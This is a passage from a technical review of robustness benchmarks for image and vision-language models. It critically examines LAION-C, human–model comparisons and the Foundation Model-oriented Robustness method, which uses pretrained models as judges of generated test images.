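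They started with the captioned ImageNet photographs that Fang and colleagues had collected, and added images from up to five other styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches. The training sets were similar in size. They tested every model on the same sketches, from classes that had no sketches in training except in the last row of the table, which serves as an upper bound.

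| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs and sketches of other classes | 19.2 |
| Photographs and the four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Photographs, the four other styles and sketches of other classes | 28.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3 |

Training on the four other styles closed a little over 40% of the gap between photographs alone and the upper bound, so a model can generalize to a style missing from its training data, but only partly.

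Sketches of other classes lowered accuracy slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspected that because the training sketches showed only some of the classes, the model had learned to assign every sketch to one of those classes, even when the sketch showed something else, such as a dog. To test this, they replaced these sketches with sketches of classes that were not possible answers in the test. Accuracy rose to 27.1% without the other styles and to 36.9% with them. A spurious correlation between style and class had cancelled the benefit of the original sketches.

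Even the most varied training data did not produce good accuracy on doodles, and the network used few of the same features for them as for the other styles.

Whether sketches are new to a model trained on clip art and doodles depends on how the styles are grouped. Kempf and colleagues treat the three as separate domains, while the 2024 experiment put them all in one. Both choices are reasonable, but where Kempf and colleagues find some generalization to a new style, that style would count as familiar under the 2024 grouping. Novelty is better described as a matter of degree, and a claim that a model is robust to "new" styles should come with a list of the styles it trained on.

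### LAION-C and the ageing of ImageNet-C

The same doubt applies to distorted images. For years the standard test was ImageNet-C (2019), which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to ImageNet's test images at five strengths. Blurred and badly compressed pictures are common on the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of these distortions and easily found images that resembled the test images. The models they evaluated kept an average accuracy near or above 60% on ImageNet-C, with little decline as the distortions grew stronger.

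A model can still lose accuracy on a distortion it was trained on. In *VLM-RobustBench* (March 2026), strong zoom blur lowered the accuracy of InternVL3.5-8B, an open model that answers questions about images, by 12.3 points. Stronger distortions aren't always more harmful, since Gemma3-12B lost 8.9 points under weak glass blur but only 4.6 under medium glass blur.

Li and colleagues wanted distortions that even a web-scale dataset would hardly contain, so they made them deliberately artificial:

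- Mosaic replaces each tile of a grid with a small photograph of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts random regions sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short coloured strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard changes the brightness of the cells of a grid in a checkerboard pattern.

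Each distortion has five intensities. To make the task manageable for people, the team merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 superclasses, such as "dog" and "boat", with 273 images each. They tested 58 vision models on the resulting set of about 131,000 distorted images.

### How strong is the evidence that LAION-C is new?

Besides the search for lookalikes, Li and colleagues offer two quantitative arguments. One uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of images through their embeddings. It summarises each collection by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its embeddings and computes

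FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With embeddings from a CLIP-trained network, the distance from LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. As a whole, then, LAION-C is less like the training data. But FID compares summaries, and a dataset of 400 million images can contain thousands of glitchy pictures without any visible effect on its mean. A search for the nearest training image to each test image, as in the 2023 experiment, would be more informative.

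Li and colleagues' other argument is that LAION-C is harder. They reason that a model with near-perfect accuracy on a test either generalizes very well or has trained on similar images, so a test on which the same models do much worse is probably further from their training data.

Low accuracy is weak evidence that the images are new, because familiar images can also be difficult. The stickers cover about 66% of the object at the lowest intensity and about 92% at the highest. Such an image would be hard to recognise even for a model trained on thousands like it. The team also tuned the highest intensity until either people or a medium-sized vision transformer did no better than chance, so low accuracy at that level is by design and doesn't show that the images are new.

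Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, separate difficulty from distance to the training data. They measure difficulty by how far a distortion lowers human accuracy:

Δ = (mean logit accuracy with distortion − mean logit accuracy without) / standard deviation without

This puts the blur, noise and low contrast in an older set of distorted images on one scale. Human accuracy was not significantly above chance in 11 of the 65 conditions, and Xu and colleagues consider the group of conditions at chance level less useful for comparing people with models. They also found that people's mistakes depended more on how difficult a condition was than on the type of distortion. This is a good reason to compare tests at equal human difficulty before calling one newer to models.

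Li and colleagues checked that their images could be recognised. They trained a large vision transformer further on more than 336,000 distorted images from ImageNet's training set and tested it again on LAION-C. Accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines, from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers, while accuracy on undistorted images barely changed. Most of the distorted images therefore still contain enough information to be recognised. The exceptions are at the strongest distortion level, where the retrained model was 14.3% accurate on Stickers, not far above the 6.25% expected from guessing.

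This experiment supports the novelty of LAION-C better than the difficulty of its images does. A model that had already seen similar distortions should gain little from training on them, but this model gained up to 43 points. It gained only about 10 on the Luminance Checkerboard, from a starting accuracy of 88.2%, so that distortion may be less novel than it looks. Running the same experiment on ImageNet-C would give a baseline for these gains.

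### Models against people

For the human baseline, 19 students sat in a dark room and viewed each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. Each student classified 600 images, for a total of 11,400 trials. Each saw only two of the distortions, so each human score comes from roughly six people. "Best person" in the table means the best student on each distortion, and the last column averages across distortions.

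| Accuracy (%) | Mosaic | Vertical Lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| EVA-G, an image classifier | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
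| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |

Li and colleagues describe a paradigm shift in which the best models now match or beat the best people on distorted images, where people were far ahead a few years earlier. The average scores support this, but EVA-G leads only because of its results on the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers. On the other three distortions the best person still beat it, although some other models came close to the best person's score or slightly exceeded it.

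The shapes and stickers are also the least convincing tests of novelty for EVA-G. EVA models are trained partly to fill in missing pieces of images, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may be why they perform so well on covered objects. If so, EVA-G's training included a similar task. The models probably also use the visible background, which works as long as objects appear in their usual settings, such as boats on water.

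The models' mistakes point the same way. Error consistency, κ, measures whether two observers fail on the same images:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. κ is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Between people and models, it stayed below about 0.45. The models have become more accurate than people, but their errors have not become much more similar to people's errors.

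LAION-C will also become a weaker test of how models handle unfamiliar distortions as researchers start choosing methods by their scores on its mosaics and stickers. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on it except for analysis, but *Back to Source* (2026) already uses its distortions to benchmark methods that adapt a model during testing.

### Multimodal models in 2026

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are long out of date. LAION-C scores for their successors are hard to find, so evidence about newer models has to come from related tests.

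Ordinary noise now lowers accuracy only a little. *Geometric Parrots* (October 2026) tested models on spatial and physical reasoning questions with increasingly noisy images. Between clean images and the noisiest ones, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 64.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 50.8% to 49.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 fell further, from 62.4% to 56.2%. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (October 2026) reports no significant loss for GLM-5.3 under mild noise on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images. When the noise was ten times stronger than the strongest mild level, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 41.3%. However, noise is common in web images, so these results are weak evidence of how models handle unfamiliar distortions.

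Silhouettes remove all texture and interior detail. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including 23 closed commercial ones, on sorting 80 silhouettes into 16 classes. By their count in August, 34 of the models were more accurate than the ten human observers. Only four of those 34, led by Claude Opus 4.6, shared as many mistakes with people as people share with one another. The silhouettes and human answers come from an earlier study and are public, so some of the models may have trained on them.

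Familiarity also affects how models identify silhouettes. *BareBones* (2026) includes a test on the outlines of Pokémon characters. Of the wrong names that open models gave, 79.2% were those of first-generation characters, which make up only 19.6% of the test. Human fans show a similar pattern, identifying about 70% of first-generation characters and almost none from later generations.

The sharpest failures appear in *GestaltBench* (November 2026). Pu, Sun and colleagues converted animal photographs into sparse black-and-white contours and into grids of text symbols, and kept only the conversions that people could still recognise.

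| Animals named correctly (%) | Photographs | Contours | Text symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.4 | 83.0 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.9 | 72.9 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.8 | 82.4 | 0.0 |
| People | – | 71.4 | 68.6 |

The newer models match or beat people on contours but fail almost completely on text symbols, where the much older GPT-4o got nearly half right. The human scores come from only seven people and about ten images of each kind, but a gap of almost 70 points is too large to be explained by the small sample. The wording of the question doesn't explain the overall weakness either. On the same 60 questions from across the benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 18.3% and two people averaged 66.7%.

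Pictures made of text symbols are probably not new to these models, since people have posted them online for decades and GPT-4o could read many of them. Something other than missing training images probably explains the results, perhaps the way newer models process or describe an image. Pu and colleagues can't tell, because they can't learn from a version number what changed in the architecture or the data.

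The reasons for the good results are similarly uncertain. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on data including ImageNet-A and images with misleading text. SigLIP 2 was the most robust overall, while versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial examples did worse than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A. Jia and colleagues suggest that SigLIP 2 may have had more varied training data, but they did not test this. Testing it would require a deletion experiment like the one Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran on LAION, which outsiders can't repeat on a model whose training images are private.

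## Foundation Model-oriented Robustness: pretrained models as generators and judges of tests

LAION-C is a fixed set of images, so it will become outdated, as ImageNet-C did. Zhang and colleagues instead generate new test images for each model by searching for alterations that make that model misclassify them. They use pretrained models such as CLIP to check that each altered image still fits its label. They call the resulting score Foundation Model-oriented Robustness (FMR).

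### The case for generating the test

A robustness test needs images that differ from the training images and whose correct labels are known. One way to get them is to alter existing images in ways that can't change what they show, such as adding faint noise or replacing the texture. A cat with a strange texture still has the outline of a cat, so nobody has to check the label. Zhang and colleagues object that using only such alterations limits the variety of the test. Mild alterations add little to the original images, and strong ones may destroy the object.

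People can also collect and label new images, as they did for ImageNet-Sketch. Such images can look very different from photographs, but they are expensive to produce and stay the same after release. When many teams use the same images to choose their methods, the top-scoring method may just be the one that suits those images best. Suppose that 100 methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, and that their errors on a test of 1,000 images are independent. The best would score about 73.6% by luck alone, and its lead would disappear on new images.

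Zhang and colleagues therefore want a test to have three properties:

- Stable labels: an altered image must still belong to the class of the original.
- Effective samples: the images must expose faults in the model under test.
- Dynamic generation: the set of images must keep changing, preferably in response to the model under test.

They know of no earlier robustness test for image models that has all three. In language research, *Dynabench* (2021) had already made testing dynamic by having people write examples that fool a current model and others verify them. FMR automates both jobs, which makes the test much cheaper to repeat, but the labels are only as reliable as the models that check them.

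### How the search works

The images come from VQGAN, a generative network. Its encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors, called the latent code. VQGAN then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in its codebook, a learned list of vectors, and its decoder builds an image from the result. The version that Zhang and colleagues use has 16,384 codebook entries and one vector for each 16-by-16-pixel square, so a 224-by-224-pixel image becomes a 14-by-14 grid of vectors. Changing these vectors can alter textures, colours and even shapes, which is hard to do by making small changes to individual pixels.

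For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. VQGAN encodes the image.
2. The tested model classifies the decoded image, and the gradient of its loss gives the direction in which a change to the latent code would raise that loss.
3. The search moves the latent code a small step in this direction, with a step size of 0.001, and VQGAN decodes the new code into an altered image.
4. The surrogate oracle, the stand-in for a human judge, classifies the altered image.
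5. If the oracle's label matches the original label, the search continues from the altered image. If it doesn't, the search stops and keeps the last image that passed.
6. After 50 steps the search stops in any case.

In the published paper, the surrogate oracle is a majority vote among three pretrained models. One is CLIP, with the prompt "an image of" followed by the class name. The others are CoCa, which also learned from images and text, and a ConvNeXt trained to resist adversarial examples. An earlier version used CLIP alone.

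As an optimization problem, the search looks like this:

maximize ℓ( θ(x̂), y ) over x̂ = g(x, b) with b < B, subject to h(x̂) = y

Here x is the original image and y is its label. The generator g turns x into an altered image x̂ in b steps of computation. The budget B limits b, which keeps x̂ from drifting too far from x. The tested model's prediction for x̂ is θ(x̂), and ℓ is its loss. The constraint h(x̂) = y requires the surrogate oracle h to give x̂ the original label. Without this constraint, the search could raise the loss by turning a cat into a dog, and the tested model would be penalized for correctly predicting "dog".

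The step-by-step procedure solves this problem only approximately. It stops at the first rejected image, even if a later one would have passed, and keeps the last approved image without checking that its loss is the highest so far. If the oracle rejects the first altered image, the procedure uses the original image, which would make the test easier. This fallback didn't affect the main results, because the first altered image always passed at a step size of 0.001.

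### The score

Standard accuracy (SA) is accuracy on the clean test set, and perturbed accuracy (PA) is accuracy on the altered images that the search produces. FMR is their quotient:

FMR = PA / SA × 100%

An ordinary ResNet-50 has a standard accuracy of 76.26% and a perturbed accuracy of 30.59% after the search alters the images, so its FMR is 30.59 / 76.26 = 40.11%. A model that lost no accuracy would score 100%.

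Zhang and colleagues interpret the distance from 100% as the gap between the tested model and the foundation model, since the search keeps only altered images that the surrogate oracle classifies correctly. Every model they tested scored far below 100%, which they take as a hint that training on more diverse data, as was done for CLIP, would improve robustness. The scores don't support that conclusion, because the search looks for images that the tested model gets wrong and discards those that the oracle gets wrong. Almost any pair of models would therefore show a gap in the oracle's favour. With a ResNet-50 as the oracle and CLIP as the tested model, CLIP would probably look weaker.

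A harder problem is that each model is tested on different images. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model may outscore another on a different test set just because its set was easier. They intend FMR to solve this by comparing every model with the same oracle. But the oracle scores 100% on every generated set, and standard accuracy comes from the clean images, so neither number measures how hard the altered images are. A model whose gradients guide the search poorly would be tested on milder alterations and get a higher FMR, even if a better search could fool it as easily as other models.

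Designers of tests for language models face the same trade-off. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), a survey of tests that change over time, lists correctness and stable complexity among its criteria for judging them. FMR checks for correctness but gives up stable complexity by fitting the images to each model.

Dividing by standard accuracy can also inflate the FMR of a model that does badly on clean images. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained on adversarial examples. The ordinary network had an FMR of 57.79% and a standard accuracy of 95.38%, while the adversarially trained one had an FMR of 66.18% and a standard accuracy of 85.70%. Multiplying FMR by standard accuracy gives perturbed accuracies of 55.1% and 56.7%, so most of the adversarially trained network's lead in FMR comes from its lower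 standard accuracy. FMR is therefore best read alongside both standard and perturbed accuracy, especially when standard accuracies differ by several points.

### Results for ordinary ImageNet models

The table compares four models trained on ImageNet, with all figures in percent. ResNet-50 and the much newer ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. ViT is a plain vision transformer, and Swin is a transformer that mixes information within small windows of the image.

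| Model | Standard accuracy | FMR, CLIP alone as oracle | FMR, vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.26 | 43.47 | 40.11 |
| ViT | 82.40 | 50.55 | 48.02 |
| ConvNeXt | 82.05 | 58.11 | 55.38 |
| Swin | 81.67 | 69.73 | 67.26 |

The three newer models differ by less than a point in standard accuracy but by up to 19 points in FMR, so dividing by standard accuracy can't explain the FMR gap. ViT has the highest standard accuracy in the table and the lowest FMR of the three, so the gap can't be predicted from standard accuracy.

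Zhang and colleagues suspect that part of the gap between ResNet-50 and the newer models comes from data augmentation, which alters training images at random. The newer models were trained on images that were blended with others, had a piece of another image pasted in, or had a random rectangle erased. ResNet-50 was trained without any of these alterations. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained with similar augmentation, scores about as well as most of the transformers, which fits the explanation. But ConvNeXt also differs from ResNet-50 in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation.

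Zhang and colleagues propose the number of attention heads as another cause of Swin's high score. Each head in a transformer layer computes its own weighting of the parts of an image, and Swin has more heads than the other transformers in the comparison. They trained four versions of Swin of about the same size but with different numbers of heads. With CLIP as the oracle, FMR rose with the number of heads, from 64.85% to 67.48%, 69.73% and 69.97%. They conclude that more heads make a model more robust but somewhat reduce its clean accuracy.

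The last step of that rise occurred only because FMR divides perturbed accuracy by standard accuracy. Both fell between the third and fourth versions, but standard accuracy fell proportionally more, from 81.67% to 81.05%, while perturbed accuracy fell from about 56.9% to 56.7%. The number of heads also leaves much of the variation in FMR unexplained. Twins, another transformer, has the same head counts as the second version of Swin, but its FMR is 60.25%, which is 7 points lower.

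High accuracy on an easy dataset did not ensure robustness. LeNet, a small network, classifies 99.09% of handwritten digits correctly, but its FMR was only 28.04% with CLIP as the oracle.

### Models tuned for ImageNet-C

If fixed benchmarks mislead researchers, methods that did well on ImageNet-C should do less well on newly generated images. Zhang and colleagues tested this with versions of ResNet-50 from the ImageNet-C leaderboard. SIN trains on ImageNet images repainted in the styles of artworks, so texture no longer indicates the class. ANT trains on noise that a second network generates to fool the classifier. AugMix trains on blends of several randomly altered copies of an image. Discrete Adversarial Training (DAT) trains on images that VQGAN has altered.

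| Training of the ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | FMR, CLIP alone as oracle | FMR, vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.20 | 43.47 | 40.11 |
| SIN | 45.19 | 42.90 | 40.07 |
| ANT | 50.41 | 42.92 | 40.14 |
| AugMix | 48.31 | 53.36 | 50.68 |
| DAT | 68.00 | 71.35 | 68.66 |

SIN and ANT raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 6 and 11 points but brought no gain in FMR. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these methods fit the benchmark rather than the real world, and that this proves the need for a dynamic test. They point out that SIN scores even lower than the ordinary model. With the three-model vote, its deficit is 0.04 points, which is no real difference, because chance alone would move each perturbed accuracy by about 0.2 points even on all 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set.

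The lack of any gain is real, but it may have another explanation. ImageNet-C measures average accuracy over a fixed list of distortions, while the FMR search looks for whichever alteration hurts the tested model most. A network can get better at recognising noisy photographs and still have other weaknesses that the search finds. SIN and ANT may therefore have learned something useful about noise and texture that doesn't raise their scores on this test.

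The top two methods are also the same on both tests. DAT comes first, and AugMix combined with DeepAugment comes second. DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through altered image-to-image networks. The combination scores 58.10% on ImageNet-C and has an FMR of 58.19% with CLIP as the oracle.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at the altered images. When they tested the DeepAugment model, the search gave a fish chicken-like skin and a more chicken-like head. When they tested SIN, which had learned to rely less on texture, the search changed shapes as well. They take this as evidence that the search adapts to each model's weaknesses. The examples are suggestive, but there are only a few. The fish with a chicken-like head also shows how much depends on the oracle. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the images look unnatural, since nothing in the search rewards realism.

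### Why DAT scores so high

DAT's lead is large, and its training suggests a reason. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, designed the method around VQGAN. With Q for the whole passage through encoder, codebook and decoder, DAT solves

min_θ E[ max_δ ℓ( Q(x + δ), y, θ ) ]

The inner part looks for a change δ to the image x that raises the classifier's loss after VQGAN has rebuilt the image. The outer part adjusts the classifier's weights θ to lower the loss on those rebuilt images. In practice, DAT passes the image through VQGAN, takes one step along the gradient of the loss, passes the result through VQGAN again and trains the classifier on the output.

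The FMR search does nearly the same thing at test time. It also uses VQGAN to make images that raise the classifier's loss, but it changes the latent code directly and takes up to 50 small steps. A model trained with DAT has therefore already been trained on images similar to those in the test. Zhang and colleagues interpret its score as support for DAT's idea of altering images in a space of meaningful visual units instead of pixels, but training on VQGAN images could produce the same score.

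Results on natural shifts favour the familiarity explanation. The table lists the accuracies that Mao and colleagues report for versions of ResNet-50 on renditions and sketches, alongside the FMR scores with CLIP as the oracle.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.2 | 24.1 | 43.5 |
| DeepAugment | 42.2 | 29.5 | 46.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 46.8 | 32.6 | 58.2 |
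| DAT | 41.9 | 27.3 | 71.4 |

DAT is slightly worse than DeepAugment on renditions and sketches, yet its FMR is 25 points higher. If DAT is excluded, the models rank in the same order in all three columns.

The two papers may not have tested the same DAT model. Zhang and colleagues report 68.00% accuracy for DAT on ImageNet-C, almost 29 points above the ordinary ResNet-50. Mao and colleagues found only a small improvement from DAT alone, with an ImageNet-C error score of 74.16 against 76.70 for the ordinary model. The standard accuracies are nearly identical, at 76.57% and 76.52%, but a mix-up of models or figures would weaken the comparison.

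### Swapping the generator

VQGAN might favour some models over others, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with four other generators. ADM and Improved DDPM are diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. Efficient-VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into a random code and learns to rebuild them. StyleGAN-XL was trained against a second network that learned to distinguish generated images from real ones. The table gives the FMR of the ResNet-50 versions with CLIP as the oracle.

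| Training | ADM | Improved DDPM | Efficient-VDVAE | StyleGAN-XL | VQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.84 | 42.63 | 41.14 | 42.93 | 43.47 |
| ANT | 43.21 | 44.08 | 42.39 | 43.29 | 42.92 |
| SIN | 43.58 | 43.43 | 42.32 | 42.58 | 42.90 |
| ANT and SIN | 43.92 | 45.26 | 44.20 | 44.57 | 43.52 |
| DeepAugment | 45.04 | 46.47 | 45.75 | 46.57 | 46.33 |
| AugMix | 52.77 | 53.69 | 53.42 | 52.57 | 53.36 |
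| DeepAugment and AugMix | 57.98 | 57.65 | 55.23 | 55.64 | 58.19 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their findings hold for every generator, which is true of the large differences. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix always ranks first, followed by AugMix alone and then DeepAugment alone, and no score changes by more than about 3 points.

The order of the bottom three models does change with the generator. The ordinary ResNet-50 scores higher than both SIN and ANT with ADM and VQGAN, but lower than both with Improved DDPM and Efficient-VDVAE. With Efficient-VDVAE, SIN is ahead of the ordinary model by 1.18 points. Whether SIN is worse than no special training therefore depends on the generator. It scores lower than the ordinary model with three generators and higher with two, never by more than 1.2 points.

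This experiment omits DAT, the model for which the choice of generator matters most. If DAT's lead shrank sharply on images from a diffusion model, familiarity with VQGAN would be the likely explanation for it, but if the lead held, Zhang and colleagues' explanation would be much more plausible.

### A cheaper search

The search can waste computation on changes that turn the object into something else, because the oracle then rejects the image. To reduce this waste, Zhang and colleagues looked for the dimensions of VQGAN's latent code that control style rather than content.

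They first ran the search on a set of images and stored each image's latent code from before and after. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart, by solving

min_w Σ ℓ( e·w, l ) + λ‖w‖₁

Here e is a latent code, l is 0 for an original and 1 for an altered image, and w holds one weight per dimension. The last term is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty drives most weights to exactly zero, leaving nonzero weights only on the dimensions the classifier needs.

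On a nine-class version of ImageNet, only 0.69% of the dimensions kept a nonzero weight, and the sparse version of the search changes only these. Zhang and colleagues report that this cut the run time by 12.7% on the nine-class set and by 28.5% on full ImageNet, and they conclude that the test is feasible with limited computing resources. By their own ImageNet measurements, however, the run time on a single graphics processor fell by 22.2%, from 52,602 seconds (14.6 hours) for the full search to 40,946 seconds (11.4 hours) for the sparse one. The 28.5% figure results from dividing the saving by the shorter time.

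The saving is small relative to the number of dimensions removed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the extra work of masking and unmasking the code each time they compute a gradient. The selected dimensions also differ between datasets, so each new dataset needs a new selection.

It is less clear that these dimensions represent style. The classifier learned to recognise where the search had changed the code, and the search may change content as well as style. The classifier was also only 69% accurate on ImageNet and 72% on the nine-class set, compared with 50% for guessing, so the few dimensions it used captured only part of the change.

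### Testing other models on the same images

Generating a separate test for every model takes a lot of computation, which could be reduced by generating the images once and sharing them. To see how well this works, Zhang and colleagues generated CIFAR-10 images against one ResNet and tested eight other networks on them, including a second ResNet from a new training run. The last column of the table shows perturbed accuracy, calculated from the other two.

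| Model | Standard accuracy | FMR | Perturbed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet used in the search | 95.38 | 54.17 | 51.7 |
| ResNet, second training run | 94.67 | 66.23 | 62.7 |
| EfficientNet | 91.37 | 68.48 | 62.6 |
| MobileNet | 91.63 | 68.72 | 63.0 |
| SimpleDLA | 92.25 | 66.16 | 61.0 |
| VGG | 93.54 | 70.57 | 66.0 |
| PreActResNet | 94.06 | 67.25 | 63.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 95.06 | 66.68 | 63.4 |
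| DenseNet | 95.26 | 66.43 | 63.3 |

The altered images are hard for all the networks, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the images could also serve as a fixed benchmark. They released two such sets, one generated against a ConvNeXt and one against a ViT. Part of the difficulty is specific to the network the images were generated against. The second ResNet differs from the first only in its training run, yet its FMR is 12 points higher. Its drop from 100% is still about three quarters as large as the first ResNet's, and it does no worse than networks with quite different architectures.

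Zhang and colleagues also cite VGG, which has middling standard accuracy but the highest FMR, as support for the view that more accurate networks aren't automatically more robust. VGG also stands out in perturbed accuracy. MobileNet and EfficientNet rank next because FMR divides perturbed accuracy by standard accuracy. On this shared set of images, DenseNet gets slightly more right than either of them, but it ranks below both because it is also better on clean images.

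Testing the adversarially trained network on shared images greatly overstates its robustness. Its FMR was 95.96% on images generated against the ordinary network, but only 66.18% on images generated against itself. Similarly, a grayscale network scored 66.06% on images generated against a colour network, but only 44.76% on images generated against itself. It may have done better on the colour network's images because many of those alterations shift colours. These two cases are the best evidence in the paper for dynamic tests, because a fixed set would have missed much of the weakness in both networks.

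Zhang and colleagues also trained a network on generated images, but they could generate only one altered copy of the training set, and the benefit was mostly limited to the kind of images it contained. The retrained network had an FMR of 89.10% on images generated against the ordinary network, but 69.58% on images generated against itself. Its standard accuracy also fell, from 95.38% to 87.41%. When each network was tested on images generated against it, perturbed accuracy rose only from 55.1% for the ordinary network to 60.8% for the retrained one.

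Repeating this cycle of testing and retraining may not help for long. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied a model in which people alternate between collecting data and fitting a classifier to it. They proved that accuracy improves at first but can stall after only three rounds, and that wrong labels make the limits stricter. Their result concerns benchmarks whose data feed back into training, so it doesn't apply to a single FMR evaluation. It would apply if researchers repeatedly trained on new FMR images, and every wrongly approved image would then add label noise.

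Scores are also harder to compare over time when the test changes. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of benchmarks for robots and other embodied agents, recommends releasing snapshots of refreshed benchmarks and recording the versions of the models and evaluators. FMR requires such records even for a single model, because the score depends on the oracle. The same ResNet-50 scores 43.47% with CLIP as the oracle and 40.11% with the vote of three, a difference more than 80 times as large as SIN's supposed deficit.

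## How far a pretrained model can be trusted as judge

Zhang and colleagues use CLIP or a vote among three pretrained models instead of a human judge. They assume that these judges label images correctly, that a low FMR shows how far a model trails them, and that scores remain comparable when each model is tested on different images. They also argue that a pool of foundation models is statistically more stable than a fixed dataset. Readers can check most of these claims against numbers in the paper.

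### What happens when the judge rejects too much

The clearest failure comes from a test on the nine-class version of ImageNet, with CLIP as the judge and a ResNet-18 as the tested network. Zhang and colleagues raised the search's step size from 0.001 to 0.1, which was enough for CLIP to reject some images after a single step. The table shows results for five of the nine classes, in percent.

| Class | Approved, step size 0.1 | FMR, step size 0.1 | FMR, step size 0.001 |
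|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 95.33 | 17.98 | 18.09 |
| Bird | 96.00 | 28.13 | 27.68 |
| Insect | 78.00 | 33.88 | 23.16 |
| Fish | 76.67 | 45.33 | 25.13 |
| Primate | 48.00 | 62.21 | 27.11 |
| All nine classes | 81.63 | 30.28 | 23.94 |

With large steps, the ResNet-18 looks more than three times as robust on primates as on dogs. The percentages correspond to 150 images per class, so CLIP accepted 72 altered primates, and the ResNet-18 classified 43 of them correctly. Dividing that 59.7% by the network's 96% accuracy on clean primates gives 62.21%. The 78 images that CLIP rejected don't count towards the score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the uneven mix of images on the web left CLIP able to recognise only the easier altered primates, which were also easy for the ResNet-18. CLIP's weakness as a judge would then have inflated the ResNet-18's robustness score.

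Their remedy is a small step size. At 0.001, CLIP approved every image, and the FMR for primates fell to 27.11%. The scores fell most in the three classes where CLIP had rejected the most images, which supports their explanation.

However, a 100% approval rate doesn't prove that the labels are right. The rate describes the first altered image, which has barely changed at this step size, while the image used for the score can come up to 50 steps later. Because the search stops when the judge first rejects an image, many test images may lie close to the limit of what the judge accepts, where it is most likely to make mistakes.

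Zhang and colleagues report 100% approval on every dataset, which is also puzzling for full ImageNet. The version of CLIP they used labels only 62.6% of ImageNet correctly without further training, according to *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025), so on its own it should reject more than a third of the photographs even before they are altered. The other two judges can outvote it, but they presumably make mistakes too. Perhaps the test left out photographs that the judges get wrong. Perturbed accuracy would then be measured on images that are easy for the judges, and standard accuracy on all images.

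Another experiment in the paper suggests the same problem. Zhang and colleagues started the search from CIFAR-10 images already adversarially altered to mislead the tested network. They reason that if such changes also confused CLIP, it would discard the heavily altered images and keep the easy ones, which would raise FMR. FMR rose from 57.80% to 65.79%, which by their reasoning is a warning sign, although they say it barely changed.

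Wrongly approved images have the opposite effect. Suppose a network is right on 60% of the valid images, but one in five approved images no longer shows its original class. If the network correctly identifies what those images now show, the test counts those answers as errors, and measured accuracy falls to 48%.

Voting reduces both kinds of mistake only to the extent that the judges fail on different images. If three judges are each wrong on 10% of images, the majority is wrong on 2.8% when their mistakes are independent, but still on 10% when they are all wrong on the same images. CLIP and CoCa both learned from images paired with text, so they probably share some mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report no human labels for the generated images, so the rate of wrong approvals is unknown.

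### How often generated images keep their label

Generators that work without a judge give some idea of that rate. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and a diffusion model. For each one, a genetic algorithm searched the latent codes. It repeatedly kept the ten most promising of 25 candidates, recombined them and added random noise, until the classifier scored another class above the intended one.

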